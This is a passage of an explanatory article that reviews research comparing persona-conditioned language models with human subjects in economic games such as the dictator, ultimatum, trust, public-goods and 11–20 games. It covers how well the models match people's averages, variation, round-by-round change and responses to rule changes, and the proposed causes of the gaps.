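# When persona-conditioned language models disagree with human experiments: which result to trust

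## What is a persona-conditioned model, and what human results is it compared with?

A persona-conditioned model is a language model that a researcher has instructed, in its prompt, to answer as a person with stated traits, history or demographics. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which, and uses this to continue a text, called the prompt. Social scientists use persona-conditioned models as stand-ins for participants in experiments. They describe a person, explain an economic game, ask for a choice, and repeat this until they have enough choices to compare with those of real players. The published result from the real players is the human baseline. When the two disagree, the problem may be in the model, the wording of the prompt or the human study, and nobody can tell which without knowing how the simulation was set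 up and what people did in the original game.

The practice goes back to two papers. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person backstories built from demographic facts and used it to simulate the answers of American survey respondents. They called this silicon sampling. A silicon sample is a set of simulated subjects meant to stand in for a human sample, and each simulated subject is one run of the model standing in for one participant. They reasoned that the model contains many biases rather than one, so the right backstory would bring out the attitudes of the right group. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), Horton, Filippas and Manning applied the idea to economics. Economists work out what *Homo economicus*, an imaginary rational agent, would do with a given budget and preferences, and Horton and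 colleagues call a language model in the same role *Homo silicus*. Later evidence on how well silicon samples match people is mixed, according to the overview in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

### One simulated experiment, step by step

The experiments that Horton and colleagues simulated include six dictator games that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin ran with human subjects in a 2002 paper. In a dictator game, one player alone decides what each player gets. In a typical game from the set, Person B chooses between "Left", which gives 400 to Person A and 600 to B, and "Right", which gives 700 to A and 300 to B.

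Each prompt began with a one-sentence persona, such as "You only care about fairness between players"; other versions replaced fairness with the total payoff or the player's own payoff. The prompt then described the game and asked for a choice of allocation. The researchers ran every combination of persona and game 100 times on each of four models, and did the same with no persona. Each run starts with no record of earlier runs unless the researcher adds one to the prompt, so the 100 runs count as 100 separate subjects. Their answers vary because of temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Here it was 1; at 0 the model gives nearly the same answer every time. The researchers then compared the share of simulated subjects who chose an option with the share of human subjects who did, which was 52% for "Left" in one of the six games.

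Such counts are informative only over several games. In the example above, the fairness persona should pick "Left" because the gap between the players is 200 there and 400 under the other option. The selfish persona should also pick "Left", because it would receive 600. The persona that cares about the total has no reason to prefer either option, since both add up to 1,000.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) identified each persona only by a title and surname, such as Ms. Olson, which hints at gender and ethnic background without stating either. The prompt describes the situation this person faced and stops just before the decision. For questions with a fixed set of answers, the researchers didn't need to sample responses. They took the probability the model assigned to each permitted ending and rescaled these probabilities to sum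 to 1. If the model gives "accept" a probability of $q_a$ and "reject" a probability of $q_r$, the simulated chance of acceptance is $q_a/(q_a+q_r)$. The denominator, which they call the validity rate, is the probability that the model answers in the required form. They reworded each prompt until that rate was close to 1 before looking at the outcomes, so that they could not steer the wording toward the result they expected.

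That precaution matters because the researcher has so much freedom. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four decisions behind any silicon sample: which model to use, what temperature to set or how much reasoning to allow, how much demographic detail to supply, and how to administer the response scale. People who run human experiments make comparable decisions, but they cannot rerun a whole study as quickly. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum. The speed and low cost are much of the method's appeal, but they also let a researcher try many settings and report one.

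### Kinds of persona

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, sort personas by the information they contain. Demographic personas list attributes such as age, sex, education, income and party. Personality personas list character traits. Narrative personas give a life story, with memories, goals and daily routines. These three types usually describe invented people, who can at best resemble a group. Other personas are based on real individuals, using either long interviews or measured traits and attitudes. Choi and colleagues took survey answers from 522 Korean adults in their thirties, covering 65 items each on topics such as family background, education and taste in the arts, and had models predict what each person would pay for a concert or an exhibition. Personas based on real individuals allow a much stricter test, because each prediction can be compared with that person's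 actual answer.

The one-sentence personas of the dictator games fit badly into this scheme because they state the preference that the game is supposed to reveal. A model told to care only about its own payoff is following an instruction when it takes the larger payoff, so the result is weak evidence about selfishness in anybody. Whether this is a fault depends on the research question. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of social simulations built on language models, gives the example of a study that assigns highly selfish dispositions to most of its simulated players. This design is legitimate for studying how selfish people behave, but it predetermines the outcome if the study is about how people in general share.

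### The games and their human baselines

Economic games are attractive tests because theory gives a sharp prediction for each one and people reliably depart from it. The predictions here assume that players care only about their own money. Most are Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In the standard dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum and may give any part of it to an anonymous partner. Theory predicts that the dictator will keep everything. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of the human experiments found that dictators gave about 28% of the sum on average. Zhang and Ortmann repeated the analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and found it robust with one important exception. Giving falls when the rules also let the dictator take money from the partner, an effect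 Engel had reported as insignificant. The 28% average therefore depends on which options the dictator has, and it can't serve as a baseline for Charness and Rabin's two-option games, where nobody could give 28%.

The ultimatum game adds a veto for the responder. A proposer offers the responder a share of, say, $10. If the responder accepts, the split stands, and if not, both players get nothing. If both care only about money, the responder accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who knows this offers the smallest amount possible. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders refused 16.2% of offers. Mean offers in individual studies ranged from 26% among 21 participants in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan.

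Oosterbeek and colleagues also left out experiments in which no real money was at stake. Simulated subjects can't win money, so every comparison with this baseline is between paid human choices and unpaid simulated ones. This may not matter much for offers, because the offered share falls by less than six percentage points between the smallest and largest stakes in the data. Refusals are more sensitive to the stakes and become rarer as the sums grow.

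In the trust game, both players start with $10. The sender passes on any amount $x$, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns any amount $y$ of the tripled sum. The sender ends with $10-x+y$ and the receiver with $10+3x-y$. A selfish receiver returns nothing, so a sender who foresees this sends nothing. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* reports that in the original 1995 experiment, senders passed on 51.6% of their money and receivers gave back about 90% of the amount sent. *The determinants of trust* cites a meta-analysis of 162 trust games in which senders passed on 50% on average. In that paper's own samples from six countries, senders passed on 6 units out of 10, and receivers returned 34% of what they had available.

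The two return figures look far apart mainly because they have different denominators. Ninety percent of the amount sent is 30% of the tripled amount. Averages also vary considerably between studies. *Cultures of Kindness*, an early meta-analysis of 84 replications by Johnson and Mislin, includes one study in which senders passed on an average of 31% and another in which they passed on 76%. A model that sends 40% is below the mean but well inside the range of human samples.

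In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. In a common version, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. If the game is repeated for a known number of rounds, game theory still predicts defection throughout. Defection in the last round can't be punished, so both players defect then, which means defection in the round before can't be punished either, and so on back to the first round. Cooperation can be an equilibrium when the players don't know which round is the last. Suppose another round follows with probability $\delta$, and each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for good. The expected total payoff is $3/(1-\delta)$ from cooperating and $5+\delta/(1-\delta)$ from defecting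 now, so cooperation is an equilibrium once $\delta$ reaches one half.

The repeated game has no single human cooperation rate to use as a baseline. In a 2018 survey of experiments in which players didn't know which round would be the last, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs and on the chance of another round. When players know the number of rounds, they tend to cooperate early and defect toward the end. Any comparison therefore needs a human study with the same payoffs and stopping rule.

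A public-goods game is the same conflict in a group. In the version that matters here, four players hold 20 points each and decide how many to contribute to a common pot. Each point contributed returns 0.4 to every player, and so 1.6 to the group. A player who contributes $c_i$ earns

$$20-c_i+0.4\,(c_1+c_2+c_3+c_4).$$

A player who contributes a point gets only 0.4 back, so in theory nobody contributes and everyone ends with 20. If all four players contributed everything, each would end with 32. In John Ledyard's 1995 survey of the field, human contributions start near half of the endowment and decline in later rounds. A model can match this human baseline in the first round and still fail to reproduce the decline.

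Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to show how many steps ahead people think. Each of two players asks for a whole number of shekels between 11 and 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

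No single number is an equilibrium, so theory predicts a mixture. Every request that players use in it must earn the same on average, and a request of 20 earns 20 for certain. A request of 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance has to be 5%. The same reasoning gives 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% falls on 15, and anything lower earns less than 20. Arad and Rubinstein put the game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv:

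| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |

Nearly three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19, which corresponds to one to three steps of reasoning. Later studies support the result, which would otherwise rest on a thin baseline of economics students at a single university. Goeree, Louis and Zhang replicated it in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game* (2016), and Lindner and Sutter found in *Level-k Reasoning and Time Pressure in the 11-20 Money Request Game* that play stays away from equilibrium even when people repeat the game. How far any of these human results should serve as the standard is a separate problem, and a serious one for some of them.

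### Claims about models and claims about people

The same set of runs can support two different claims. If a model with no persona keeps choosing the option with the larger total payoff, a researcher may conclude that this model, under this prompt, favors efficiency, or that people do. *The PIMMUR Principles* makes this distinction among the aims of simulation research: some studies test whether human social behavior appears spontaneously in a language model, which is a property of the AI, and others use the model as a proxy to find out whether some factor produces a behavior in humans.

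Human data that disagree leave the claim about the model standing. The runs are direct evidence of what the model does, and if the students in Charness and Rabin's laboratory chose differently, the model still chose as it did. This holds even when the question is whether the model behaves like a person. A human baseline is necessary to answer that, but a mismatch simply means that the answer is no. (Claims about models can fail for reasons of their own, for instance if the behavior disappears when somebody rewords the prompt.)

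Human data are direct evidence for a claim about people, while simulated runs are indirect, so when the two disagree, the error is most often in the simulation. Horton and colleagues say that they want tools for understanding humans, not to study the models' behavior for its own sake, and that simulated results will still need empirical confirmation. They therefore recommend modest uses: piloting an experiment, checking whether the wording of a question matters, and finding effects worth testing on people.

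### What a model's answer stands for

A claim about people can't be checked until we know which people the model's answer represents. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes three readings. The model may be a single representative agent whose answer is a guess at the typical human response. It may stand for the whole population, with each run a random draw from everything people do. Or it may be a collection of identities that can answer as a particular person or kind of person when given the right persona. The first reading calls for a test against the most common human choice, the second against the full spread of choices, and the third against the person or group the persona describes.

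Mixing them up gives strange results. Liang discusses a study by Mei and colleagues that scored models by how common their choices are among humans. Averaged across games, the models' choices were more common among humans than those of a randomly picked human. Liang warns that a model that always gave the most frequent human answer would get the best possible score. In the 11–20 game, for example, a model that picks 17 every time matches 32% of the students, while a randomly picked student's choice matches, on average, only about 22% of the 108. The model scores higher than the average student, although it reproduces none of the variation between students.

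Treating each run as a draw from the population has a more basic problem. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate calls. When they asked for the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70 and 30. The problem persisted with personas. When the researchers put the same survey question to the same persona 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs they tried gave the same answer every time.

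They then used 100 opinion questions to compare two ways of estimating what Americans think. Pooling one answer from each of 100 personas left a distance of 0.46 from the real survey, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Asking the model once, with no persona, to state the distribution of answers cut the distance to 0.22. These were survey questions, not games, but the equilibrium of the 11–20 game is also a distribution of answers. A model that always gives its most likely answer would miss that equilibrium even if it could state the percentages. Near-unanimity in a silicon sample is therefore very weak evidence that people would agree.

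## Where do models and people behave differently in economic games?

Models and people can differ in their average choice, in how much individuals vary, in how behavior changes from round to round, and in how they respond to a new rule. A model that matches people in one of these respects often fails to match them in another, so whether it seems human-like depends on what the researchers measured, which in most comparisons has been averages.

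### Average choices

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reviewed fifteen studies from 2022 to 2026 and found that models differ from people in consistent ways. Models split money more evenly in bargaining games, cooperate more in social dilemmas, and play closer to the Nash equilibrium in guessing games. The size of these differences is much harder to establish, because Teo looked for it in the abstracts, which rarely give comparable numbers. The one clear estimate for cooperation comes from a single-round prisoner's dilemma, in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

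The results are also less consistent than they look. In a prisoner's dilemma the equilibrium is to defect, so being more cooperative than people and being closer to equilibrium are opposite errors. A summary that allows both would fit almost any model. In Teo's own table, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than a typical human player in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, while Llama 3 cooperated less. The table also shows that two of the fifteen studies had no human comparison.

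*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) applied a stricter test, called SILICA, to twelve open-weight models. SILICA has five environments, each with a published human result for comparison: a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public-goods game, a set of one-shot bargaining games, the 11–20 game, and a naming game in which 24 agents have to agree on a name. A test with too few runs can miss a real difference between a model and people, so Bin Tareaf used equivalence tests. A model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human value lay inside a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 5 percentage points for ultimatum offers and dictator gifts, 7 for the trust game and 10 for the public-goods game. Bin Tareaf posted the plan publicly about three hours before the first run.

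Only one of the twelve models matched the human average in the ultimatum game, and none did in the dictator game. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperated in 20% to 50% of rounds, while ten models cooperated in at least 73% and the other two in at most 7%. The human range pools studies with different designs, so a model slightly outside it might still match some human group, but none of the models was that close. The models did better in the naming game, where ten of the twelve settled on a shared name, as human groups do.

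In the public-goods game, matching people in the first round is weak evidence that models weigh the dilemma as people do. Eight of the 11 models with complete data contributed amounts within the margin around the human value of one half, though one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, was exactly on the edge at 40%. Five of the other seven also offered about half of the money in the ultimatum game, where that counts as a miss because people offer 40%. A model that simply picks the middle of the scale would produce both results.

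Bin Tareaf used models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so these results may not hold for the most capable systems. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten widely used models, including several leading ones from 2025 that newer models have since replaced. The study reused the instructions from an ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where human proposers offered 19% on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37% and Claude Opus 4.1 20%. Kimi K1.5 offered 6%, DeepSeek-R1 4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%, all far below the human average.

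People in this experiment offered less than half of the pooled average of 40%, at least partly because of the instructions. These explain that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer, and that the proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 make offers fairly close to the pooled average, but about twice as large as those of people who read the same instructions. Comparing models with the average from a differently worded experiment can hide a real disagreement.

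Instructions can also shift a model's contributions across most of the possible range. In the public-goods game simulated in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), an instruction to maximize final earnings left contributions near zero. In SILICA's version of the game, most models ended up contributing more than three quarters of their points. An average from one prompt is therefore poor evidence of how generous or selfish a model generally is.

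### How much answers vary

The human baseline for the 11–20 game is the full distribution of 108 students' requests, so models can be compared on more than an average. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) gave the game to eight models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, two versions of Claude 3 and four Llama models. The prompt contained only the rules and a request for a number with a reason. Each model played 1,000 separate sessions at a temperature of 0.5.

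The students' requests averaged 17.1 shekels, with a standard deviation of 2.0. GPT-4 asked for 19 in every session. Claude 3 Opus asked for 19 nearly every time, and Claude 3 Sonnet for 20. When the researchers repeated the experiment six months later, Sonnet had switched to 19. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.5, with a standard deviation of 2.6. Its requests varied more than the students' did, but this did not make them more humanlike, because they were scattered over the whole range while the students' were concentrated on 17 and 18.

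In the 11–20 game, a request of 19 is two steps of reasoning short of 17, the most common human request. Models instead reason further than people do in the beauty contest, where each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The equilibrium is 0. According to Teo's *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people's first guesses cluster near 37, while frontier models in a 2025 study by Alekseenko and colleagues guessed around 18. Models therefore have no fixed depth of reasoning that a researcher could correct for. Familiarity may explain some of the difference between the games, since the models that Gao and colleagues tested could usually recite the rules of the beauty contest but almost never those of the 11–20 game.

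To measure the gap between models and students, Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and, on their scale, about 0.69 when they do not overlap. A model that always asks for 19 scores 0.50. The researchers then tried to close the gap in several ways:

| What the model received | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 0.50 | 0.42 |
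| An added "Let's think step by step" | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The role of a rational player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The role of a human player | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| The rules in Chinese | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Arad and Rubinstein's paper to consult | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Further training on the students' choices | 0.01 (GPT-4o) | 0.03 |

Telling the models to take a deep breath, or that the task mattered to the user's career, had very little effect on the largest ones. Adding demographic profiles from 143 American participants didn't make the answers more varied or more humanlike. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly copied them, and their requests clustered around the numbers in the examples. Access to the original paper brought the models' answers much closer to the students', but the difference remained statistically significant.

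Only the retrained GPT-4o produced a distribution that did not differ significantly from the students'. Gao and colleagues had trained it on the same 108 choices they used for the comparison. The match shows that GPT-4o can learn a published distribution, which is of little use to a researcher who wants to know how people would play a new game. Centaur, a model that other researchers trained on a large body of human experimental data, had not been trained on those choices and scored 0.20.

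A simulation can track average human behavior closely and still show too little variation between individuals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, ran a public-goods game in which followers saw how much a leader had contributed, and whether the leader had any choice about it, before making their own contributions. Across six versions of the game, the average contributions of simulated followers correlated at 0.915 with those of 120 human participants, but individual responses varied 20 to 300 times less among the models than among people. If that is a ratio of variances, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 4 to 17. The number of participants an experiment needs grows in proportion to the variance, so anyone who planned a human study from these simulated responses would recruit far too few people.

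### Change over rounds

In SILICA's benchmark for typical human play in a public-goods game, contributions fall from 50% of the endowment in round 1 to 15% in round 10. None of the 11 models ended within 10 points of the human figure of 15%. Seven contributed more in round 10 than in round 1, including Gemma 2, which rose from 50% to 99%. Three contributed the same amount in both rounds. Only Qwen3-32B declined, from 15% to 0%.

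Much simpler programs behave more like people. Bin Tareaf also ran the game with conditional cooperators, which follow a fixed rule of giving more when others give more. Their contributions fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, a basic learning rule from the 1990s cooperated in 42% of rounds, inside the human range that all twelve language models missed. The environment therefore allows human-like play, so the failure lies with the models or their prompts.

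Teo also found no decline in contributions in Qwen2.5, an older family of open-weight models. Teo tested 360 combinations of model size, temperature, numerical precision, type of training and wording, and compared the results with those of 96 people who had played the game in St. Gallen. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. Teo then varied the information the models received about the length of the game. They cooperated more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a fixed end, as theory predicts. But they did not defect in the last round, even when the prompt identified it.

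Teo concludes that the models recognize the type of game rather than work through it round by round. This may not hold beyond Qwen2.5. A larger 2026 benchmark by Affonso, which Teo cites, tested 25 models on 38 games and found that cooperation collapsed in the last round of a finite game.

The lack of variation between simulated subjects may explain part of the missing decline. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) had groups of four models play a public-goods game for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate. When o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, replaced some players, the remaining GPT-4o players cooperated less and less. GPT-4o can evidently respond to free riders, but there are none in a group of nearly identical generous players. Human groups usually include some free riders because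 people vary in how generous they are.

### Response to a change in the rules

This kind of disagreement may be the most serious, because social scientists often want to know what effect an institution would have. In the best-known version of the public-goods game with punishment, players see what each person contributed and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found in 2000 that people's contributions stay high when punishment is possible, instead of declining.

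SILICA lets players punish each other by spending one point to remove three. In 4 of the 9 models that Bin Tareaf could compare, this option lowered last-round contributions, by as much as 53 percentage points. In the median model, at least one player punished in 97% of runs. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment (a rank correlation of −0.84 over 11 models) and did not change in the two models that never punished. This suggests that simulated subjects react to punishment by giving less, but with so few models, some other trait could be driving both the spending and the fall.

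Most models also had little room to increase their contributions as people did when punishment was allowed. Without punishment, 8 of the 11 models still contributed at least 78% in the last round, compared with 15% for people. A model that shows no increase has therefore not clearly failed to reproduce the human result. The large falls are stronger evidence of a mismatch, because they go in the opposite direction.

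People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse the offer, than they give in the dictator game. Polachek and colleagues found that only five of their ten models did the same, among them GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.1. The other five, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave more in the dictator game. Human offers in the Indian experiment also became a smaller share of the total as the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Most models' offers tended to shrink too, but more weakly and with reversals. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's offers declined steadily, and they were tiny to begin with.

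*Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, used language models to repeat a prisoner's dilemma experiment in which 162 Japanese students could keep 100, 200 or 400 yen or give the other player double that amount. The students cooperated less as the sum grew. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more as it grew, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost every time, whatever the sum.

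Each simulated subject made all three decisions in one prompt. In every model except DeepSeek-R1, cooperation was highest in the first game on the list and lowest in the third, regardless of the stakes. For GPT-3.5 and Gemini, average cooperation across all stakes was close to the students' rate for 100 yen. A researcher who had not varied the order could have mistaken this match for a successful replication.

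Gao and colleagues changed the rules of the 11–20 game in two ways that Arad and Rubinstein had already tested on people. One variant also pays the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11. This makes 20 a more attractive starting point, and people choose 19 more often. GPT-4 chose 19 every time under both the original rules and this variant. The other variant charges the same three shekels for any request below 20. People's choices hardly change, but GPT-3.5 went from scattered requests to choosing 19 in every session.

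Models can show the same effects as people but in different proportions. In the leader experiment by Wang and colleagues, both people and models gave more when the leader gave more and when the leader had no choice about the amount. The standardized effect of the amount was 0.79 for models and 0.49 for people, while the effect of the leader's freedom to choose was 0.10 for models and 0.25 for people. A researcher relying on the simulation would have found both effects but badly underestimated how much people care about intentions.

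### Proposed causes

A common explanation is that developers train models to be agreeable. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and on human ratings, a process usually called alignment. Raters may well prefer answers that sound fair and cooperative. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (Bian, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used collections of ratings favor emotionally positive and repetitive answers, and that simulated chats from eight models were more positive and repetitive than human chats. This is only a correlation, and it comes from conversation, where being agreeable costs no money.

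Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, came much closer to an experiment by comparing 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned version from the same developer. They had each model assign probabilities to the options people faced in 10,050 decisions in bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated two-player games. The base model's probabilities correlated better with human choices in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Base models still did better by about five to one when both models received identical text, so the wording of the prompt does not explain the result.

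Aligned models had the advantage instead in one-shot games, where they won by about four to one, and in the first round of the longer games. This fits SILICA's finding that models resemble people at the start of a public-goods game and diverge from them later. These results are good evidence that alignment makes models worse at predicting how people behave once they have a history with each other. They do not show that agreeableness is responsible, since alignment combines several kinds of training, and predicting a person's move is a different task from choosing one's own. Teo compared the models' own moves and found that aligned Qwen2.5 models opened the public-goods game with higher contributions than their base versions, as expected if alignment makes models more agreeable. Agreeableness does not explain why some models offer 2% or always defect.

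A preference for the typical answer would explain the lack of variation better. Gao and colleagues got about the same results in the 11–20 game at a temperature of 1 as at 0.5. In Teo's experiment, higher temperatures widened the spread of first-round contributions but did not reproduce the mixture of strategies behind the human spread. Base and aligned versions differed hardly at all in first-round spread, which is evidence against the view of many researchers that alignment causes the narrowing. Teo's results come from one game and one family of models, so the cause of the low variation remains open.

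Training in reasoning has the most direct experimental support, at least as a cause of lower cooperation. Li and Shirado gave GPT-4o a one-shot public-goods game and varied only how it reached its answer. It cooperated in 96% of trials with no intermediate steps, about 60% less often with five or six steps, and in 33% of trials with fifteen. Asking it to reconsider its first decision had a similar effect. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to ensure self-interest. The steps may have lowered cooperation by introducing a selfish goal, rather than simply by giving the model more time to think.

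Li and Shirado also compared four models with reasoning counterparts from the same company. The first figure in each cell is for the version without extended reasoning:

| Models | Share given, dictator game | Cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation, public-goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
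| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Reasoning lowers every figure, but by very different amounts, and Claude barely changed in the two cooperation games. Lower giving is sometimes closer to human behavior. In the dictator game, reasoning brought three of the four models close to the 28% that people give. In the prisoner's dilemma, it took two models from far above the human rate to far below it. These figures also depend on the instructions. DeepSeek-R1 gave 28% here but almost nothing in the dictator game run by Polachek and colleagues, whose prompt advised the proposer to give as little as possible.

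Comparing pairs of models from the same company gives weaker evidence than the experiment on GPT-4o, because the two models may differ in more than reasoning. The only reasoning-trained model in SILICA, a small one derived from DeepSeek-R1, still cooperated in 73% of prisoner's dilemma rounds.

Teo's review proposes a more general explanation. Behavioral economists often describe a human choice as the classical strategic answer plus a correction, written $\delta$, which Teo attributes to people's limited capacity to compute. Models have read the worked solutions to famous games, so on this account they can retrieve the strategic answer and skip the correction:

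$$y_{\text{human}} = y_{\text{strategic}} + \delta, \qquad y_{\text{model}} = y_{\text{strategic}}.$$

The idea that models give the strategic answer fits the beauty contest and some reasoning models. It fits the social dilemmas badly, because the strategic answer there is to contribute nothing and defect, and most models in SILICA did close to the opposite. Teo proposes four tests that could separate human corrections from whatever models add, such as checking whether the correction survives a paraphrase of the game, but reports no results from them.

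Some of the disagreement may simply come from models misreading the rules. When Gao and colleagues asked for reasons, both Claude 3 models sometimes justified a request of 20 by stating that the bonus goes to the player who asks for one shekel more, when it actually goes to the player who asks for one shekel less. Such explanations are unreliable evidence of how a model reached its choice. GPT-4's explanation for picking 19 was loss aversion, but it also picked 19 in the variant where every lower request was equally costly. Still, a misreading is easy to check for, and researchers should rule it out before looking for a deeper difference between models and people.

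## Does giving the model a persona bring it closer to people?

Most of the disagreements described so far come from models given a persona with little detail or none at all. This suggests that a model should behave more like a person if the persona describes that person better. The evidence supports this for some averages. It is weaker for differences between kinds of people, and there is almost none for a particular person's choices in economic games.

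A simulation can match people in three separate ways. In the dictator game, it matches the population average if the simulated dictators give about 28% overall. It matches differences between groups if the kinds of simulated subjects who give more are the kinds of people who give more. It matches individuals if the subject built from one woman's data gives what she gave. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) points out that shuffling the predictions among the simulated subjects leaves the average and the spread unchanged but assigns the predictions to the wrong people. Of the 52 empirical studies the paper reviewed, 35 tested only averages, 11 went no further than the spread of answers, and 6 compared predictions with individuals' answers to several questions.

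A claim that personas help also needs a comparison with the same model without one, which several of the studies below lack.

### Invented people

Ma (2026), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, tested thin personas in the dictator game, using GPT-4o and open-weight models from four families. Each trial combined random demographic details, such as age, sex, education and income, with a random Myers–Briggs personality type. Ma also varied the situation, for instance by telling the dictator that the two players were friends or would meet afterward. Ma then estimated how each factor changed the share the dictator gave and compared the direction of each effect with human studies.

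The best model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with people on 10 of 14 factors, but GPT-4o agreed on only 2, neither of them a trait of the persona. A higher income made Gemma 2 and Llama personas more generous and Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 personas less generous, so whether richer people appeared to give more would depend on the choice of model. In most models, giving also clustered at nothing and half. People often choose those amounts too, but in Engel's meta-analysis about four in ten chose something other than nothing, half or everything. Ma reports no runs without a persona, so the study shows that personas were not enough to make the models match people, but it can't show whether they helped.

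*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (da Silva, Minetto and colleagues, 2026) directly compared results with and without personas on a different task, in which a small open-weight model rated 50 street scenes from negative to positive. It tested 24 personas that combined sex, income, politics and personality, running each one 50 times, for 1,200 simulated subjects. Five runs with no persona agreed with the human ratings at least as well. On the five-point scale, they scored 0.43 on a measure that weights all categories equally, compared with 0.31 for the personas. With only 50 images, the gap is uncertain, but there is no sign that the personas helped.

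The scoring rewards agreement with the most common human rating, which is a little unfair to personas because they are meant to reproduce disagreement among people. But they didn't reproduce that disagreement either. Runs with the same persona were usually almost unanimous, the persona's sex made no measurable difference, and its politics made very little. Personas also made the ratings more extreme: 78% fell at the two ends of the scale, compared with about 65% without personas and 35% among people.

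Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, varied a single trait for which they had human data: the dark factor of personality, a tendency to pursue one's own interest at other people's expense. They wrote descriptions of five levels of the trait and gave them to 17 open-weight models in an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers chose between an even split and keeping €32 for themselves. Responders decided whether to accept the remaining €8. The human baseline came from 4,166 people who had completed a questionnaire on the trait and played the same game.

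Among proposers, the models reproduced the group difference but exaggerated it. The models' rate of fair offers fell from 91% at the lowest level of the trait to 17% at the highest, while people's fell from 90% to 34%. The overall gap was much larger, at 49% for models and 81% for people, partly because Ferraz and colleagues created equal numbers of simulated subjects at every level. The human average of 81% implies that most people scored toward the low end.

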